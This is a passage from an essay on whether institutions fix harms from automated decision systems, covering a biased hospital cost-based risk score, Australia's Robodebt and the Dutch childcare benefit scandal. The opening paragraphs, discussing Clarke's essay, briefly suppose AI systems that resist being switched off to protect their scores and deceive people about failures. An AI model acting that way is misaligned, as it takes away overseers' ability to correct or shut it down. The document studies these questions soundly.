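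A harm can also last a long time even when it is obvious to those who suffer it. Clarke considers the expectation that people will "eventually realise that something has gone wrong" and gives five reasons they might still not recover. Companies and governments that stopped using the systems would fall behind those that did not. People who profit from the systems would lobby against change. People would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong, since the figures would look excellent. Society might have grown dependent on the systems and lost the skills to replace them. And the systems might resist being switched off, because that would lower their scores.

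Only disagreement over the figures and any deception by the systems would stop people from noticing the problem. The other obstacles affect whether people decide to act and whether they can change the system. Climate change, one of Clarke's precedents, shows that noticing a problem doesn't always lead people to act on it. Scientists agreed by the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to it, but individual companies still did better by burning fossil fuels. In a comment on Clarke's essay, Shah thought that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck, and that the other three obstacles mattered less.

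They also disagreed about how easily people could investigate. Clarke expected tampering with the figures to be harder to catch in AI systems than it had been at CompStat, because human institutions are at least somewhat open to inspection. Shah replied that machine-learning systems are much more interpretable than humans, so replacing people one by one need not make an institution more opaque. A third commenter, Ofer, objected that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because one can ask the editor. AI systems that explain their decisions in plain language narrow that difference if the explanations are accurate.

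Delay does harm even if people eventually find every flaw. A measured flaw with a 50% chance of being removed each round lasts two rounds on average, while an unmeasured flaw with a 2% chance lasts fifty. If both do the same damage per round, the unmeasured flaw does 25 times as much in total. An unmeasured flaw that does only a twenty-fifth as much damage per round is much easier to tolerate, but over its lifetime it does as much damage as a measured flaw that causes an immediate scandal.

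## A hospital risk score that measured cost instead of need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, scores of this kind are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The software was doing what its developer had trained it to do, which was to predict how much each patient would cost.

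### Why cost looked like a sensible proxy

The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and detailed costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. It does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked them to consider enrolling the patient.

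Ideally, the score would have identified the patients who would benefit most from extra care. That is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared both with and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. But no database records need as a single number, and a developer must give the software one number to predict, known as the label. This developer chose total medical spending, so the tool the hospital bought found the most expensive patients, who were not necessarily those with the greatest needs.

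Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable. Sicker patients cost more on average, insurers already record what they pay, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The choice was also normal. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

A patient's cost depends on getting care as well as needing it. If two people have the same four illnesses but only one can take time off work to see a specialist, the one who can will cost more. Everyone in the study had insurance, yet Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

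The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients at the same level of illness. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, and race can also matter directly, through discrimination or Black patients' lower trust in the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of cost will on average give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

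### Patients with equal scores

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers linked each patient's score to later insurance claims and health records, and then compared Black and White patients who had the same score. Their test for the absence of bias was

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

where R is the risk score, Y is the outcome that the score should track, and E stands for the average. The answer depends on what one uses as Y.

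| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two sides are nearly equal when Y is cost, so the score passes, but it fails when Y is illness. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

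A count of illnesses is itself a proxy for health, because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

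To measure how much the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a hospital without it. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

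The simulation behind the second figure used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, so the figure does not forecast what a better score would achieve. When the researchers trained a new algorithm to predict active chronic illnesses in advance, 26.7% of its highest-risk group were Black, still almost double the 14.1% for a similar algorithm trained to predict total cost.

### Why the usual checks missed it

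The flaw went unmeasured because the industry judged such scores by how accurately they predicted cost, and this one was accurate for both groups. The harm became clear only when someone compared the scores with patients' health.

Black patients were getting too few places for how sick they were, but a manager looking at simple figures by race might have concluded that they were getting more than their share. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of those enrolled. They also cost more per year on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2.

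Checking accuracy would not have led the developer to a better label either. The researchers trained three algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict a different label, and looked at the patients each one ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| The algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in this group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in this group |
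|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none does badly on the others. A developer who tests how well they predict total cost will keep the one trained on total cost and see no reason to doubt it.

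Predicting cost was probably the wrong objective even for a hospital that only wanted to save money. Care management programmes do not seem to reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Such a hospital would probably do better to predict avoidable costs, and that change alone would raise the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

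### What the doctors changed

Doctors and managers kept their formal authority. Doctors could recommend patients with lower scores, and managers could move the thresholds or stop using the software. Obermeyer and colleagues examined how far human judgment had offset the score by comparing the patients who entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with simulated groups of the same size.

If the hospital had picked patients at random from each score level, in the proportions it actually enrolled, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black. The real figure was 19.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had picked the patients predicted to have the most illnesses at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. People working with the score achieved about a tenth of the improvement that was possible without changing anyone's score.

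The enrolled patients were also not noticeably sicker than a random draw. They had 3.3% of all the active chronic illnesses in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random group and 6.4% for the group chosen by predicted illness. These comparisons don't isolate doctors' judgment, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended. Doctors may also have had good reasons for their choices that the data did not record, such as a patient being unlikely to take part.

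Even a conscientious doctor could easily miss the problem. A doctor sees one patient at a time and can tell that this patient is ill, but not that White patients elsewhere with the same score are healthier. The doctor also gets no prompt about a sick patient whose low spending puts them below the 55th percentile. Most of the real authority over enrolment had therefore passed from doctors to whoever chose the label.

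Human review can change far more when the reviewer can judge each case on its own merits. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports on a pilot in which Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, uses AI to screen requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised this to 84%, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which gives them a reason to prefer a strict system. Still, a clinician can examine a wrongly refused request, whereas the bias in the risk score was a pattern across thousands of patients.

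### How the researchers and the developer corrected it

Academic researchers, not the hospital's staff or the developer, first reported the flaw, and they needed unusual access to do so. Developers usually keep such algorithms secret, so outsiders can often show that results differ between groups but not why. This team had the scores, the input data, the label the algorithm was trained to predict and the patients' later health. Much of this was already in the hospital's own records. The missing step was to compare patients' scores with how sick they were, by race.

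The researchers could not have traced the cause without the label. If they had found only the gap in illness, the hospital might have blamed its doctors or a faulty prediction. Because they could also show that the algorithm predicted cost accurately, they knew that the developer had to change what it predicted.

The researchers contacted the developer only after they had finished their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. With the same patients, inputs and training process, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

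This is encouraging for people who expect institutions to correct such errors. The developer co-operated without a lawsuit or an order from a regulator, and the repair needed no new statistical method. However, the 84% comes from a trial on the developer's data, and the two sides planned to put improvements into a later version of the product. The hospital's data also show that the flaw was there by 2013, six years before the study came out. Hospital managers could have stopped using the score during that time but had no reason to, and only the developer could change the label for every customer.

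### Later audits

The study drew attention to the choice of label. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in healthcare algorithms. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Its authors tried the checklist on models that predict whether patients will soon return to hospital.

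A checklist prompts people to ask the question, but they still need a method for answering it. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) noted that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use produce biased results. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests one candidate, a tool called AEquity, on the cost example. With data on only 1,024 patients, the tool could identify which of three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses) would produce the least bias. That makes an audit much easier, but someone must first have recorded a better label than cost and thought to include it.

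### US rules in 2026

Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified health-record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists 31 items they must disclose, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and what its known risks are. Developers must also manage those risks. In October 2026 ONC issued a rule that ends both duties on 28 December.

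ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, and that safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor such tools. These committees can still demand the information in their contracts, but many decision tools fall outside the FDA's review.

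Disclosure alone probably would not have exposed the flaw in the cost score, since the industry openly used cost as its standard and nobody in the hospital seems to have acted on that. But a committee that already suspected a problem could have used the disclosed information to trace it. After 28 December, whether a committee can get that information will depend on what each hospital has negotiated.

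The 2024 nondiscrimination rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. According to Fierce Healthcare, it covers tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, so it would apply to a score like this one. The duty falls on the hospitals and insurers that use the tools, and the American College of Radiology summarises it as avoiding biased decisions when using clinical algorithms. A federal court struck out parts of the rule in October 2025, but HHS (2026) describes those parts as the provisions on gender identity, which leaves the duty about algorithms in place. A hospital that looked only for tools that use race as an input would have approved the cost score, because race was not one of its inputs.

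Another HHS rule may make the duty harder to enforce. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and HHS used to apply the ban to both intentional discrimination and policies with a discriminatory effect. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for effects alone, arguing that such liability went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals to balance patients by race. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, published a critique arguing that a similar Justice Department change misrepresented the law and could profoundly affect health policy.

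Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how far the duty about algorithms still covers unintended disparities. The cost score produced such a disparity. Its developer left race out and chose the same label as the rest of the industry, so a regulator looking for intent would probably have found none.

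## Two welfare systems whose harms were reported for years

The hospital's managers had no reason to think that their risk score put sicker Black patients behind healthier White ones, and the developer helped to repair the score once researchers had explained the flaw. That case fits the expectation that institutions will fix a serious harm as soon as people can see it. Two welfare scandals, one Australian and one Dutch, are harder to reconcile with that expectation, because officials carried on despite years of complaints from the people who were losing money.

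### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) tried to recover overpaid benefits through a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt". The computer followed fixed rules and did not use AI, so a clerk with a calculator could have checked its results. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the public inquiry and set out the scheme's history in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023).

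Under Australian law, a benefit depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight, so that someone with no work this fortnight gets help this fortnight. But employers report pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole financial year. DHS compared those reports with what recipients had declared. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, DHS used income averaging, in which a computer divided the employer's figure evenly over the period and counted the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

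Suppose that recipients may earn $150 a fortnight without penalty and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. (These thresholds are invented, and all dollars here are Australian.) A casual worker finds no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims a benefit. She then gets a job at $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and has earned $26,000 by the end of the year. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. But the computer averages her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights and applies the result, $1,000, to each fortnight for which she declared zero. It calculates that DHS overpaid her by (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = $425 each time, and bills her for 13 × 425 = $5,525. DHS then adds a 10% penalty.

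A man earns $1,000 every fortnight of the same year. He claims the benefit for the first 13 fortnights and declares no earnings, so he does owe the money.

| | Casual worker | Man with a steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings over the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| True debt | $0 | $5,525 |
| Bill, before the penalty | $5,525 | $5,525 |

Averaged income works as a proxy for fortnightly income for people with steady pay, but many benefit recipients do not have steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation that it is especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

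Before Robodebt, DHS seldom used averaging, and when it did, the recipient had often agreed that the figure was right. Under Robodebt, DHS normally used averaging when people didn't respond. Many letters went to old addresses. Some people logged on and confirmed their yearly total, which was correct, but were not warned that DHS would then average it. According to the Royal Commission, by 27 January 2017 DHS had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

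### A savings target that wrong debts helped to meet

The government that took office in 2013 had promised to control the budget and reduce debt. Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That May the government budgeted for $1.7 billion in savings over five years from a package of welfare measures, with most of the money to come from Robodebt.

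The old method could not have produced such a sum. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, and recipients had to prove their earnings from up to five years earlier. DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. To save on staff, DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

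The target was doubtful even on its own terms, because a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment. Officers had also already reviewed the worst files from those years, where most of the recoverable money probably was.

A savings figure counts real and false debts alike. If the casual worker and the man with the steady job both pay their bills, each adds $5,525 to the government's savings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records that in 2014 DHS staff compared averaged debts with the amounts they had worked out manually, and found that just over 95% differed. But DHS made this comparison only once, and nobody was ever required to report the error rate along with the savings.

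DHS had announced that about 80% of its letters ended in a debt. In early 2017, critics called the other 20% the error rate, which DHS denied. Neither figure measured how many of those debts were wrong. The casual worker would be counted in the 80%, because her letter ended in a debt.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Morrison was briefed in February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation, and he agreed that the two departments should develop the scheme and pursue the necessary changes. The proposal that reached Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging. It stated, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would not change, and that no legislation was necessary.

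Cabinet approved the scheme. Ministers had full formal authority over it, but DHS officials controlled what most ministers knew about it, and approval was reasonable given that information. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that some subordinates will withhold information in this way. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people, and its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a DHS official had intentionally misled DSS colleagues while they were preparing the proposal.

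DHS tested a manual version on 2,600 people in mid-2015, and about 60% did not respond when it tried to contact them. Averaging applied by default to people who did not respond, so this implied that many debts would be calculated by averaging. Staff drafted a brief for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission thought the secretary might have heard the results orally instead. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her supervisor and then her director that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. A year later she wrote to the secretary, who did not engage with her concerns.

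From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week. By December, newspapers were widely reporting on people with demonstrably false debts, some of whom had first heard about the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month and explained exactly why averaging produced wrong figures. By July 2017 the minister then in charge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families named the scheme as a factor.

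Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. Instead it improved the scheme's details. DHS suspended averaging for some cases until August and introduced a manual step before any averaged calculation, but the person doing that step was there to help apply the same rule.

The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, also began an inquiry in January 2017. DSS first withheld the 2014 legal advice and sent a new opinion, which said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed, DSS sent both and falsely claimed that DHS had changed the process between the two opinions. In April the Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate given the available information. Ministers then used this report against every other critic for two years.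 An overseer who depends on the agency he oversees for evidence can therefore miss the problem and also make later complaints easier to dismiss.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither of the two officials to prosecutors because the admissible evidence would not have been enough for a criminal case. It also found that the other four people, including Morrison and the former DHS secretary, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

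People with a false debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several won. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence to calculate a debt. DHS did not appeal. It recalculated the debts of those who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so others with the same problem could not easily find out that DHS had already lost. Like the school board that replaced its supplier but kept the scoring rule, DHS kept using a flawed rule, even though the tribunal had identified the problem.

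In 2018 DSS asked an outside law firm about this kind of averaging, and the firm replied in August that the law did not permit it. DSS left the advice in draft and did not act on it.

Two people then took their cases to the Federal Court, where a loss would have been public. DHS tried to end the first case by recalculating the woman's debt at zero. Its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, nearly three years after the wave of newspaper stories, it announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

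It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. If about 99,000 people had received debts based on averaged income from the online system by January 2017, most of the wrong bills probably went out after the fault was publicly known, although that count omits the earlier manual version.

Compensation has taken longer than the scheme itself. A first class action led to about $112 million in payments in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people are expected to receive a share. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, plans to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, as set out in its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual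 assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is more than the $1.7 billion the government originally expected to save with the whole package of welfare measures in its 2015 budget, although it later extended the scheme to further years and counted on more savings from it.

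### Whether incentives or missing numbers explain the delay

Robodebt failed at the third of the four steps of correction, because the government did not decide to act for three years. People noticed the harm within months of the full launch, and some staff noticed it earlier. Lawyers, charities and a tribunal traced it to averaging. Once the government decided to act, changing the system took little more than an instruction.

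Ignorance can't explain this among the officials at the centre. They could have evaluated the scheme at any time by working through a few cases with payslips, and they did so in 2014. Ignorance does explain why most of Cabinet approved the scheme, and partly why the Ombudsman cleared it, but in both cases somebody better informed had helped keep them ignorant.

One explanation is that officials had strong reasons not to act. They had promised large savings to ministers who wanted them, and admitting the flaw would have raised the question of who had known. Holmes described a pressured public service in which people either did not voice doubts about the proposal or were not heard. The rival explanation is that the numbers officials had to answer for did not include wrong debts. If that were the whole story, supplying the missing number could have ended the scheme. Yet officials had the 2014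 comparison, a list of lost tribunal cases, and so many complaints in early 2017 that the complaints system struggled to handle them. Even the savings, the figure that mattered most to them, were well below the forecast, and DHS had to hire large numbers of temporary staff because the online system did not work. By then the harm was arguably affecting several numbers that DHS kept, so on a strict reading the flaw was now being measured.

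Incentives therefore better explain the years after January 2017. Missing numbers better explain how the scheme began, since nobody preparing the budget had to estimate how many people DHS would bill wrongly. The two explanations overlap, because the numbers a superior asks about largely determine what a subordinate benefits from noticing. If Cabinet had subtracted every false debt from the savings, the same ambitious officials would have had a reason to look for false debts. The courts eventually had roughly this effect, because once the government's own lawyers expected it to lose, each false debt became money it would have to repay.

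The Australian Government has accepted 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. They include a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, publishing first-level rulings, giving frontline staff better ways to report problems, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. These would mostly help people notice and trace a flaw, but those steps were not what delayed Robodebt's correction. Holmes wrote that much would depend on the will of the government of the day.

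### How the Dutch tax authority chose whom to check

The Dutch scandal did involve machine learning, though people made the decisions that ruined families. The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare through a branch of the tax authority. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it. NL Times (2020) reports that from 2012 on, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or underpaid their own share of the cost. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons and claimed back what they had already received. A parent with a small shortfall could lose a whole year's benefit, and many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

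The tax authority used what it called a risk classification model to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications which characteristics tended to go with mistakes, then scored each new application for the risk that it was inaccurate. An official examined the high-scoring applications by hand but received no information about why the model had chosen a particular family.

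The policy was supposed to catch fraud, but it relied on a score meant to predict mistakes. Mistakes are a poor proxy for fraud, because a person who struggles with official Dutch may make several without intending to cheat. Officials could have corrected for this by asking whether a mistake was innocent. Instead, according to the Associated Press, the parliamentary inquiry found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could be enough to start a fraud investigation.

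In *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, the data protection authority describes three ways in which data on nationality was kept or used. The tax authority kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted in 2014, and still had them for some 1.4 million people in May 2018. It also used applicants' nationality in its search for organised fraud, and gave the model an indicator of whether an applicant was Dutch. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws also revealed a secret blacklist of people whom officials suspected, sometimes on unsubstantiated tips. Being on this list raised a parent's risk score.

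Human review did little to correct such a bias. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch parents each send in 1,000 applications, and 200 in each group contain a mistake. The model selects 100 Dutch and 300 non-Dutch applications for review, and within each group it does no better than chance. Reviewers who make no errors will find about 20 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 60 among the non-Dutch parents. All of these mistakes are real, but non-Dutch parents lose their benefit three times as often. If the model then learns from these results and counts every unchecked application as correct, it will estimate an error rate of 2% for Dutch parents and 6% for non-Dutch parents, although the true rate is 20% for both.

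A reviewer in this example sees one file after another, finds real mistakes and has no reason to distrust the selection of files. The hospital's doctors were in much the same position.

### How outsiders saw the pattern

Unlike the reviewers, a childcare centre in Almere had a list of parents it knew. It noticed that half of them had lost their benefit and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven found that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. According to DutchNews.nl (2019), the two took their concerns to the data protection authority, which opened an investigation, and RTL Nieuws and Trouw reported on it in May 2019. The tax authority denied at the time that it used nationality in this way.

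Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, had taken up the parents' cause. In DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020), Leijten argues that people in government had missed the warning signs so often that the failure was systematic. The House of Representatives held an inquiry and published *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) that December. Its committee blamed ministers and civil servants, but also parliament itself and the judges. Administrative courts should have protected the parents, but for years they had upheld the tax authority's severe interpretation of the law.

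The government resigned in January 2021, having already promised at least €30,000 to each affected family. That November, the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). A second, broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in 2024. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the state had removed hundreds of children from their homes as a result of the affair.

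Correction broke down earlier here than in Australia. The parents noticed the harm at once but could not trace its cause, because nobody gave them reasons, and the reviewers could not have told them what the model had based its score on. People who saw only single files were poorly placed to notice the discrimination. There was also a failure to decide, despite warnings. The fourth step went badly too, as the tax authority was required to delete the dual-nationality records by 2014 and still had not done so in 2018.

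The affair also gives some support to the missing-numbers explanation. The childcare centre needed only to count its own parents by background to see that something was wrong. The tax authority had far more data, including the nationality field, and could have made the same count nationwide. The political climate also gave its officials an incentive to be severe towards fraud, but a count would at least have deprived them of the defence that each case was about one parent's mistakes.

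### The state of Dutch redress in 2026

The *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the government's progress report on the first half of the year, states that officials have completed nearly all the basic assessments of who qualifies as a victim. Much of the further compensation is still outstanding, and the government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to it by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the responsible state secretary warned that the government would miss this date unless a foundation that handles many of the claims worked faster. The foundation was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a member of parliament's questions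 to the government, cites a wait of 180 days before the foundation begins work on a claim.

The scope of the redress is also still changing. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Members of parliament took up the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

The compensation scheme also went wrong. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received €30,000 or more, at least €600 million in total, and they may keep it. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings, and real victims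 waited longer as a result. The ministry thus repeated the original pattern of ignored warnings while trying to compensate for it. This time the errors favoured the recipients, who had no reason to complain.

### What applies to systems that nobody understands

The optimists can fairly cite both cases as support. Journalists reported the harm, courts or parliaments forced the governments to act, and both practices ended. The victims also got money back, which is more than correction requires. Shah thought the most important obstacles on Clarke's list were dependence on the AI systems and resistance by them. Dependence was hardly a problem in either case, and no AI resisted. When the Australian government finally decided to stop averaging, it could go back to asking people and their employers for payslips.

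The optimists can't claim that harms get fixed quickly. In Christiano's comment section, Donald Hobson had expected people to notice a crude trick quickly, and in Australia they did, about three months after the full launch. Stopping it took another 35 months. Any argument that visible harms get fixed has to account for that delay. Replacing simple rules with AI wouldn't shorten it, because staff will still be reluctant to report bad results to superiors who have promised good ones, and superiors will still be reluctant to ask.

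The way people proved the harm is less likely to carry over. An Australian with a false debt could disprove it with payslips, if she still had them, and a lawyer could compare the averaging formula with the statute. The correct answer for each fortnight did not depend on the scheme. With an AI-designed benefit policy, or one of the factories in Christiano's story, there may be no record like a payslip to compare with the output and no rule that a judge could read. The Dutch model already had part of this problem. Reviewers could not see the reasons for its outputs, but investigators could find nationality in the list of inputs and object to it. If the tax authority had removed that field and the model had learned to infer nationality from other details, the list would have looked harmless, as it did for the hospital's cost score.

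A model is in one respect easier to investigate than an office full of people. An auditor can submit the same application twice, once as Dutch and once as not Dutch, and compare the scores. Questioning officials would not give such reliable evidence of how they treat nationality. The test works even if nobody understands the model, as long as the auditor has access to it and already suspects that nationality affects the scores.

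Officials took three years to stop a scheme that they could check with a calculator. If they could not check a system at all, they might take much longer to notice the harm and trace its cause, but it is less clear that they would take longer to decide what to do. Part of the Australian delay came from people protecting themselves because they had known about the problem. Officials who had honestly failed to understand a system would have less to hide, and might respond as quickly as the hospital software's developer did. Somebody would first have to bring them evidence that they could not explain away, and the people who managed it in these two countries had payslips or a list of the parents they knew.

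## Laws that require a human reviewer, and experiments on what reviewers do

Dutch officials examined the high-scoring benefit applications by hand, which would have satisfied a law that only required human involvement. European Union (EU) legislators and regulators know that such a law is easy to evade, and they have tried to distinguish real review from token review. They usually ask whether the reviewer had the power and knowledge to overrule the system. Experiments suggest that people can meet this standard and still let errors through, because they often disagree with the system in the wrong cases.

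### What EU law demands

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but they can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank could pay a clerk to click "confirm" on every automated refusal and argue that a person had decided. The EU's data protection authorities responded with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator wrote that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds three expectations of reviewers in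 such guidance. They should have the competence and authority to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Under some of the guidance, decisions may also count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with another loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor record, SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighted the data and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because lenders usually don't know how the agency calculates its scores. *Better together*, an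 article on fairness and human oversight, counts this among the rulings that tied fair automated decisions to human intervention.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, but SCHUFA had much of the real authority, and the Court assigned the legal duties according to real authority. The remedy still applies to one applicant at a time. A person at SCHUFA who reviews an applicant's file may find a debt that belongs to somebody else, but if the formula gives too much weight to frequent changes of address, the reviewer will apply the same formula and get the same score.

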